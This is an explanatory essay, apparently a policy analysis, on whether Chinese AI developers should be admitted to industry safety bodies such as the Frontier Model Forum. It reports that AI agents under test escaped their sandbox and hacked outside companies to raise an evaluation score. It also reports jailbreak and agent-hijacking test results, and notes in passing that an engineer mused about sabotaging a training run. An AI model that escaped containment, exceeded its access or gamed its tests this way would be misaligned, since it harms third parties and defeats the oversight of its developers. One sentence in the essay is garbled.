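# Whether Chinese AI developers should be admitted to frontier AI industry safety bodies

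## The safety bodies, the Chinese developers and what admission would mean

An industry safety body is an organisation that competing companies set up and fund to work together on dangers they share. The main one in artificial intelligence is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It deals with frontier models, roughly the general-purpose AI systems at or near the best available, and with the severe harm they could do to public safety and critical infrastructure. Its members are American companies. China has several developers that build large models, some of them close to the American ones in ability, but none is a member. Since the summer of 2026, three of the Forum's founders have also been planning a second, stricter body. Whether Chinese developers should join either one is partly a question of who shares information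 about dangerous models with whom, and partly of who writes the common rules.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The Forum is legally a business league, a kind of trade association that serves its members' common interests, under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. Business leagues may lobby, but the Forum states that it does not. Member firms fund it through fees. Chris Meserole runs it as executive director, and an operating board of representatives from the member firms oversees the work. The Forum also provides for a global advisory board with people from academia and civil society. The member firms therefore control the Forum, and a new member could expect to join the operating board as well as the mailing list.

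The Forum aims to identify best practices for frontier safety and support the development of standards, to promote independent research, and to help companies, governments, universities and civil society share safety information. Its founding announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, describes products such as technical evaluations, benchmarks and a public library of solutions that other companies could use. The Forum's aims do not make it a regulator or give it power to test a member's model or stop its release.

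The founders also planned from the beginning to work with governments. In its 2023 plan, the Frontier Model Forum offered to contribute to the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the OECD's work on AI risks and standards, and the Trade and Technology Council of the United States and the European Union. China is not a member of any of the three. This shows which governments the founders had in mind, though it doesn't prove that they intended to keep Chinese companies out.

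### Who may join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta came in after the founding. Any other firm that wants to join has to satisfy five requirements, which the Forum groups under capability, safety record and willingness to contribute:

- It must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
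- It must acknowledge in public that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
- It must provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, by a process that may end in delaying or suspending a deployment.
- It must provide evidence that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of the effects on society.
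- It must commit itself to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to helping pay for the safety work for at least three years.

The criteria include nothing about where a company has its headquarters, who owns it, or which government it answers to, so on paper a company from Hangzhou applies on the same terms as one from Paris. But meeting the criteria does not guarantee a seat. Four of the five require evidence or a commitment that somebody has to judge, and the criteria do not set a voting rule. The operating board seems likely to do the judging, in which case an applicant's competitors would decide whether to admit it.

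The requirement to publish guidelines comes close to asking for a *safety framework*, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares five of these with international risk-management standards. The five belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, all members of the Forum. The paper chose them because they are among the oldest and most established, and says the choice implies no judgement of quality. The membership criteria don't set a quality bar for guidelines either; the guidelines only have to exist and be public.

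More depends on what counts as a frontier model. The 2023 announcement reserved the term for models that go beyond the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that definition would admit only a developer whose model was better than everything on the market. By September 2024 the Forum had replaced it with a looser definition for membership, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that does better, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities, than "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The membership page of June 2025 uses the term without redefining it.

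The twelve months make a large difference. Suppose the best model in wide use a year ago scores 60 on some set of tests and the best one today scores 90. A newcomer whose model scores 65 has built a frontier model under the later definition but not under the earlier one. A developer can therefore trail the leaders by up to a year and still qualify. Because only widely deployed models count, a model that its maker keeps in the laboratory or gives only to selected partners does not raise the threshold. The Forum widened the definition to bring in more companies that could contribute. It was presumably not thinking of Chinese ones, but a fast follower could qualify under the wider definition.

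### What the members tell each other

In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share certain kinds of information. Admission would matter most directly for this part of the Forum's work, since best practices are usually published anyway. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories of information.

*Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model that could compromise its safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its own safeguards, and data poisoning, which is tampering with a model's training data. *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A report on a threat may describe the attackers, the route they took and the technical traces they left. *Capabilities of concern* are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.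 The Forum lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy, which is the ability to act without human direction.

The agreement covers only member firms. The Forum's mandate was broader, a trusted mechanism linking industry with civil society and government, and the Forum describes the present scope of sharing as applying "at this stage". It has continued this work, with a progress update in February 2026 and a paper on incident reporting and response that May. The arrangement could therefore expand to include some outsiders, although nothing in the Forum's description suggests that foreign competitors would be next.

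### The plans for a stricter body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe it as a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The American brokerage industry funds FINRA, a private organisation that polices the industry's firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

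According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, developers would have to pass them to deploy a frontier model in the United States. Independent experts would hold the majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis also wanted any company with a frontier model, as defined by a set of benchmarks, to publish technical details, keep internal security up to standard, vet key staff and adequately fund safety research, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action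 on AI safety*.

Hassabis said the rules would apply to every frontier-class model "no matter their country of origin", whether open or closed. That settles whose models the body would test but leaves open who would sit on the board or help to write the tests, so a Chinese developer could be required to submit a model to an American organisation in which it had no voice. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, points out that a test of this kind would apply to any foreign vendor that wanted American users, and might become the world's standard in practice, much as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration when they approve medicines. It would not apply to a model that a government built for its own military, since such a model needs no American customers. ITPro's reporter questioned why a Chinese company would heed an American body at all outside the US market.

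Hassabis had wanted federal oversight. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop a plan for a federal oversight body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meanwhile, according to the Hong Kong news report *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (etnet, 2026), a working group from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had met several times since July, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held that the leading laboratories must set up a standards body even if the US government did not back it.

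The result is a plan for a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan on 24 September 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. The three companies would run SAFA without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to later reports relayed by Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. What it could do to a company that broke the rules remains open. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that whether SAFA would test models itself is also open, and that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead it.

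Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and Stan notes that her own outlet had not verified it. OpenAI's public statements are less specific. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the company confirms that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea.

SAFA had probably not opened by early December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was still calling for shared standards and said the company was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. That would be odd if the standards body OpenAI helped found were already working. Two days later, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas that people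 had proposed.

No SAFA rule on foreign members has become public, and its founders still have disagreements to settle with other North American companies. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta belongs to the Forum, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and said that the real dispute is over who writes the guardrails and who gets to take part. A Chinese developer could make the same complaint.

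### The Chinese developers

The companies at issue are based in China and train their own large models. The six mentioned most often are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba and ByteDance. The first four are specialist AI companies. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, are large internet groups with their own AI laboratories.

The gap between Chinese developers and the frontier changes from month to month. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn says is almost equal to the top models of OpenAI and Anthropic and arrived much sooner than many had thought possible. Kahn also reports speculation that Moonshot used distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, or had access to advanced American chips despite export controls.

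Most of these companies publish *open-weight models*. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and once they are published, anyone can download, run and modify the model. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models kept on their own servers. This difference affects which safety promises a developer can keep, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. For an open-weight developer, a review that may delay or suspend a deployment is therefore useful almost only before release. The Chinese state has so far encouraged openness. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI, which eased speculation that Beijing might put export controls on its best models.

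### What admission could mean

People who want "China in the room" may mean quite different things by it, and the difference matters for nearly every argument on either side. A company can take part in a safety body in four ways.

- A *full member* pays its share, has a say in how the body is run and takes part in all of its work. In the Forum that would mean a place for its representative on the operating board, at least three years of financial support, and in all likelihood a signature on the information-sharing agreement.
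- A *member for some topics* has these rights in certain fields and none in the rest. It might exchange reports of jailbreaks with the others, for instance, and receive nothing about tests for biological weapons.
- An *observer* may attend some meetings and see some papers, but has no vote and no full access.
- A company on a *parallel track* stays outside altogether. It belongs to a separate Chinese body or dialogue that does similar work and exchanges some results with the Western one.

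The Forum's membership page provides only for full membership. To admit a company as an observer or only for some topics, the members would have to write new rules.

Admission to an industry safety body is different from being tested by one, having a government join an international organisation or signing a joint declaration. A company can submit its model for testing, as Hassabis wants Chinese developers to do, without becoming a member. China has called for a global AI body open to all countries, and Xi's government is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, but a state's seat in either would not give DeepSeek or Moonshot access to what American companies tell one another. In November 2026 ten AI companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, and a handful of governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international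 declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed. The declaration remains open to new endorsements, and a Chinese developer could sign it without seeing another company's list of vulnerabilities.

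## The case for admission

Nobody prominent seems to have argued publicly for admitting a Chinese developer to the Frontier Model Forum. The people usually cited on that side propose related arrangements, such as a body of governments that includes China or a pact between American and Chinese companies. The case for admission has to draw on their reasons, which apply to membership to varying degrees.

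### What its nearest supporters propose

In May 2026, hours before President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global governance body for AI that included China. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear energy and has China as a member, according to Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He said one way to build it would be to link the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, with the safety institutes other countries are creating. The body's members would be states rather than companies. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance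 of AI.

Sam Altman's proposal, published in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, leaves more room for companies. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States to lead a forum of government representatives and independent technical experts. The forum would agree on standards, assess what models can do and how dangerous they are, and restrain the commercial pressures that lead laboratories to race unsafely. Access to the technology would go to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Read literally, that would let in a Chinese company that followed the rules. But the report of his article doesn't mention China, and he offers companies that comply access to the technology rather than a share in writing the standards. He too pointed to the IAEA, which began work in 1957 while the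 United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, comes closest to proposing an arrangement between companies. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he argued that since the two governments were making no progress, companies in both countries could provide "temporary scaffolding" until the governments built something permanent. He wanted more Chinese firms to publish safety frameworks and sign the Seoul Commitments, voluntary promises made at the May 2024 AI summit to test models and set limits on dangerous capabilities. He did not propose that they join the Forum, but the Forum expects applicants to publish similar guidelines, so a Chinese company that followed his advice would also improve its application.

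### Harm crosses borders

If a model can help an amateur attack a hospital's computers and its maker publishes the weights, the hospital is in the same danger whether the maker works in Hangzhou or San Francisco. A safety body that excludes the Hangzhou company leaves that danger unaddressed, including for the Americans who set the body up. This is the simplest argument for admission, and it assumes that Chinese models are strong enough to do harm, that people outside China use them, that their safeguards are weak, and that a seat in the body would change how their makers behave.

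There is good evidence that Chinese models are widely used. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Pinterest and Airbnb have experimented with them, partly because they cost less to run, and that they often rank among the most downloaded models on developer platforms. Kimi K3 has already come close to the best American models in capability.

Singer's evidence on safeguards was an anecdote about an earlier DeepSeek model, which had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine after a jailbreak. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) later compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. In one test, CAISI staff sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the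 DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%. The staff also tried to hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, by giving them hostile instructions. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey. In the simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

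Those figures describe models from 2025, and the testers work for a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, but a gap of 94 to 8 is too wide for bias alone to explain. The gap matters less than it seems for open-weight models, because a jailbreak test measures the refusals a developer has trained into a model, and anyone who has the weights can train them out. The main protection for these models is therefore the developer's review before release.

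Several writers accept the argument up to this point but look beyond industry for the remedy. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as American AI executives claim, governance cannot be limited to a group of democracies, and it calls for a process under the United Nations General Assembly. The state-backed Global Times warned in a September 2026 editorial that excluding China from global AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. The editorial attacked an essay on slowing AI development by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and accused him of wanting to shut China out of global AI governance.

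The hardest premise to support is that membership would change a developer's behaviour, so those who look beyond industry may be right. The Forum has no power over releases, so a Chinese member could attend every workshop, publish its guidelines and still release the same weights on the same day as it would have otherwise. Admission would address the danger only if what the company learned, or its wish to stay in good standing, led it to hold a model back, and no Chinese developer has yet had the chance to show whether it would do so.

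### Warnings help most those who lack them

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their sealed environment and reached the internet. They had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook even Altman, who said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar though less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

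Every frontier company presumably includes the Chinese ones. A developer in Beijing that trains agents on tasks similar to those used elsewhere can expect similar problems. If it learns early what went wrong elsewhere, it can test for the same fault by putting its agents in a sealed environment with a deliberate gap and checking whether they use it. Otherwise, it will find out when its own agents escape, and the people harmed could be anywhere.

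ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones. On that estimate, if an American company discovered in January that its newest model could plan a certain kind of attack, a Chinese model of equal ability would arrive in July or August. A warning in January would give its makers half a year to prepare. The Forum now sends its warnings to the other leading American companies, whose models are about as capable. They would probably find the ability themselves within weeks, so by this reasoning they need the warning least.

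Cybersecurity offers a precedent. Companies in that field regularly share data on attacks and attackers' methods, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* notes. They do this because a weakness in one company's systems often exists in others' too. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks that work on models from different developers.

The argument assumes, though, that Chinese developers cannot get the warnings any other way. They could read about the summer's most serious incident in a public investigation by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR published it on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Membership would have brought the news sooner and perhaps in more detail. How much this would help depends on how much members tell each other but never publish, which outsiders cannot know.

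### Companies keep the rules they helped to write

Singer argues that an idea keeps its legitimacy in China when people can trace it to distinctively Chinese roots. This supports giving Chinese developers a role in drafting safety commitments. As an example, he cites China's launch of its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first international AI summit, in Britain. Beijing treats the two as complementary. He sees the same pattern in the safety pledges that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which resemble the Seoul Commitments and in places use identical language.

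The same reasoning applies to an industry body. A common standard for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons will need engineers to run the tests and managers to accept bad results. If DeepSeek's staff had argued over the draft and won a few changes, some of them would defend the standard inside the company, and the company could present it at home as partly its own work. If companies in San Francisco had written it without them, the same staff would have good reason to treat it as a rival's demand. Agreements among Chinese companies can also become law. Singer notes that recommendations from a Chinese industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

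Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay suggest real resentment of rules made elsewhere. China Daily, the Communist Party's English-language newspaper, compared the coordination among American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the article and reports that it also called for the United States and China to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone.

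The views of people inside the laboratories are better evidence than those of a state newspaper, which can be expected to write this. In a personal essay published in September 2026, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that comments on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. Engineers who think this way will not readily apply Anthropic's safety rules. Advocates of admission can say that shared drafting of the rules could win them over, but it is at least as likely that many of them would not want to join.

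Singer's own examples cast doubt on the drafting premise. Beijing wrote a Chinese counterpart to the Bletchley Declaration and then signed the foreign text. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, and seven months later the others adopted a similar text of their own. In both cases the Chinese version served the purpose that the argument assigns to co-authorship, without anyone joining a foreign body. A signature on a document of the Forum, an American business league, might not count as Chinese roots at all. A company joining the Forum now would also have had no part in writing its membership criteria or information-sharing agreement. The argument is stronger for SAFA, whose standards are not yet public, but it will weaken as the founders settle them.

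### Restraint needs everyone

The last argument concerns slowing down AI development. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, employees of the leading American laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints the letter and an outsider's count of the signatures: 546 at Anthropic, about a tenth of its staff, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind.

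The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that the world might need to buy time. They saw each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not call for a slowdown now. The letter doesn't mention China or any Chinese developer, but the signatories very probably had China in mind, and several said more in their own comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that transparency at home would not solve an international race. According to another comment in Mowshowitz's post, an agreement could begin with the United States and China alone.

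Amodei's essay of September 2026 is explicit about who belongs where. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies "within democratic countries" agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
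3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

Chinese companies are therefore outside the group that sets the standards, and China takes part through its government. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the China section of Amodei's essay as a ladder of four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, with one sentence on sharing incident data. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Advocates of admission can cite his account of the problem, but he does not share their solution.

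Supporters of admission can also borrow from people who oppose any slowdown. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a think tank that quotes him, concludes that the administration should talk to China about pacing. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO: AI Chips for China Are Like Nukes for North Korea* reports that at Davos in January he and Demis Hassabis were both open to a somewhat slower pace if Chinese firms would agree to it. Liu describes the same problem from the other side. He wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still develop.

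Axios calls the race between AI laboratories a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each scores higher by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and get 1 each. Meetings and shared papers do not change this, because each laboratory still gains by breaking a promise to slow down, even if the other keeps its promise.

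Suppose's place is taken here by a condition: if each laboratory values racing alone at 2 instead of 4, because it has come to believe that doing so could end in a disaster of its own making, then slowing down is the best reply to a rival that slows, but racing is still the best reply to one that races. Each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and a common body could help by letting the companies see each other's conduct.

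A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express, presents a fuller version of this game with four parameters: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. In one case, "Trust", both sides would rather pause but fear being cheated. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower sprints. According to the newspaper, Amodei's plan assumes Subversion and tries to stop the sprint with export controls, whereas in the model Subversion ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse. If that is right, telling Chinese developers in detail what went wrong at OpenAI may do more to encourage restraint than withholding chips. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how bad DeepSeek's managers think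 a catastrophe would be.

The Forum does not control the pace of anyone's research, so this argument applies mainly to a stricter body that could coordinate a slowdown, such as the one Hassabis proposed. Even then, it depends on the claim that firms left outside could overtake those inside, which ChinaTalk's analysis disputes. The analysis estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely through distillation, copying proven methods and other means. When American companies hold back their releases, Chinese ones have less to follow, and the gap may hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. The analysis concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China.

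The case for admission depends largely on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Two years is longer than either estimate of the American lead, so Chinese developers who kept up their pace could reach those levels first. American developers could probably manage a delay of a few months without them.

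## The case against admission

Opponents of admission can start with the fact that three founders of the Frontier Model Forum already use it to share information about Chinese competitors they believe are copying their models. Hardly anyone has argued explicitly against admitting Chinese developers, because hardly anyone has proposed it. The objections come mostly from people who were writing about sanctions, chip exports or breaches of contract.

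### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, is an ordinary technique that costs much less than bringing the weaker model to the same level from scratch. American laboratories distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. They object when a competitor distills their models against their terms of service, which they call *adversarial distillation*. According to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing ones.

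The suspicion of Chinese developers goes back to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival OpenAI's at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which examines American competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of training the next version of R1 on what it took, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. In passages that Reuters quoted in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees get round its restrictions through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

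Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese developers had used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | request data that led to specific researchers |
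| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, which had alarmed Washington, accounts for less than 1% of the total, while MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths. Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three attributions, in some cases because other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

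In early April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect such attempts, identify those responsible and stop them. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the version in Hindustan Times. The Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* describes the common methods without naming a country or a company. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned of "foreign rivals" who could use distillation to speed up their own AI.

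The American government then made the same accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, but not ByteDance. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and thought that Beijing tacitly encouraged it but did not direct it.

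### Allegation, proof and motive

Public records establish that Chinese researchers train domestic models on the output of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents for its investigation. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate and refine training material for smaller Qwen models. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples. The researchers published this themselves, and the amounts are tiny compared with Anthropic's 16 million exchanges.

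The more serious charges, of fraud and very large-scale organised collection, rest largely on logs that the American companies hold. Anthropic describes its evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders can judge only whether its account is plausible. I​t is plausible because the details are specific, several companies make the same complaint, and the accused have mostly not addressed the details. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. None of the three companies Anthropic accused had publicly responded when TechInformed covered the allegations. Moonshot later told Chinese media that Kimi K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). That explanation leaves open whether Moonshot's staff queried Claude.

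Chinese officials have answered for the companies, in general terms. In April, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer in a July statement about Kimi K3, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for copying to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The speed is weaker evidence than the ministry thinks, because copying can start soon after a release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

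After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and accused Washington of double standards. It also offered "constructive and professional discussions" and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the Foreign Ministry's own reply disputed none of the claims about particular companies.

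Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The best evidence so far is a delay at Z.ai, which missed its November date for GLM-5.5. One of the unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said this was partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. That suggests that Z.ai, at least, depends on distillation. But the company had also just released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, so it could evidently still improve its models.

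The American complaint is that unauthorised distillation reduces American laboratories' profits and endangers the public. According to a single anonymous source in the Bloomberg report, US officials have estimated the lost profit at billions of dollars a year, and City AM presented the joint effort mainly as a defence of the laboratories' pricing power. The danger to the public is that a model trained on Claude's answers may learn to write code as Claude does without learning to refuse the requests Claude refuses. If its maker then publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities for an attack.

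The danger is real, but distillation is only part of its cause. A Chinese model that reached the same ability through its developers' own work, with the same weak safeguards, would be just as dangerous. Distillation adds to the harm by giving Chinese models the ability sooner, but nobody has measured how much sooner. The skills Anthropic lists as targets are mostly reasoning, coding and tool use. Coding matters for cyberattacks, but none of the listed skills concerns biological weapons.

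### Showing the defences to the people they are for

Opponents of admission first raise the practical concern that Moonshot, as a full member, could read how other members recognise its accounts. Reports of distillation seem to fall under the threats that the Forum's members exchange. Moonshot can redirect its traffic within a day of a product launch, and it could change its accounts as quickly once it knew what gave them away.

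Some in Washington value the Forum mainly for this work. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, welcomed the exchange as a strong first step against Chinese industrial espionage. For people who see the Forum that way, admitting one of the accused developers would defeat its purpose.

Supporters of admission can reply that companies should have shared rules with the rivals they are defending against. The Forum says in its brief on distillation that it wants to help develop shared norms for responsible model use, but norms that only the six American members accept will not restrain the companies they complain about. Chinese developers and officials also seem to have some interest in shared rules. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers have asked the industry ministry in Beijing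 where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

This is a good argument for negotiating with Chinese developers but a weaker one for admitting them. An AI company can agree on a code of conduct with a competitor it suspects of copying its models without revealing how it detects the copying. The objection is strongest against MiniMax and Moonshot, and it would need other evidence to apply to ByteDance.

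### What the company learns, the state may learn

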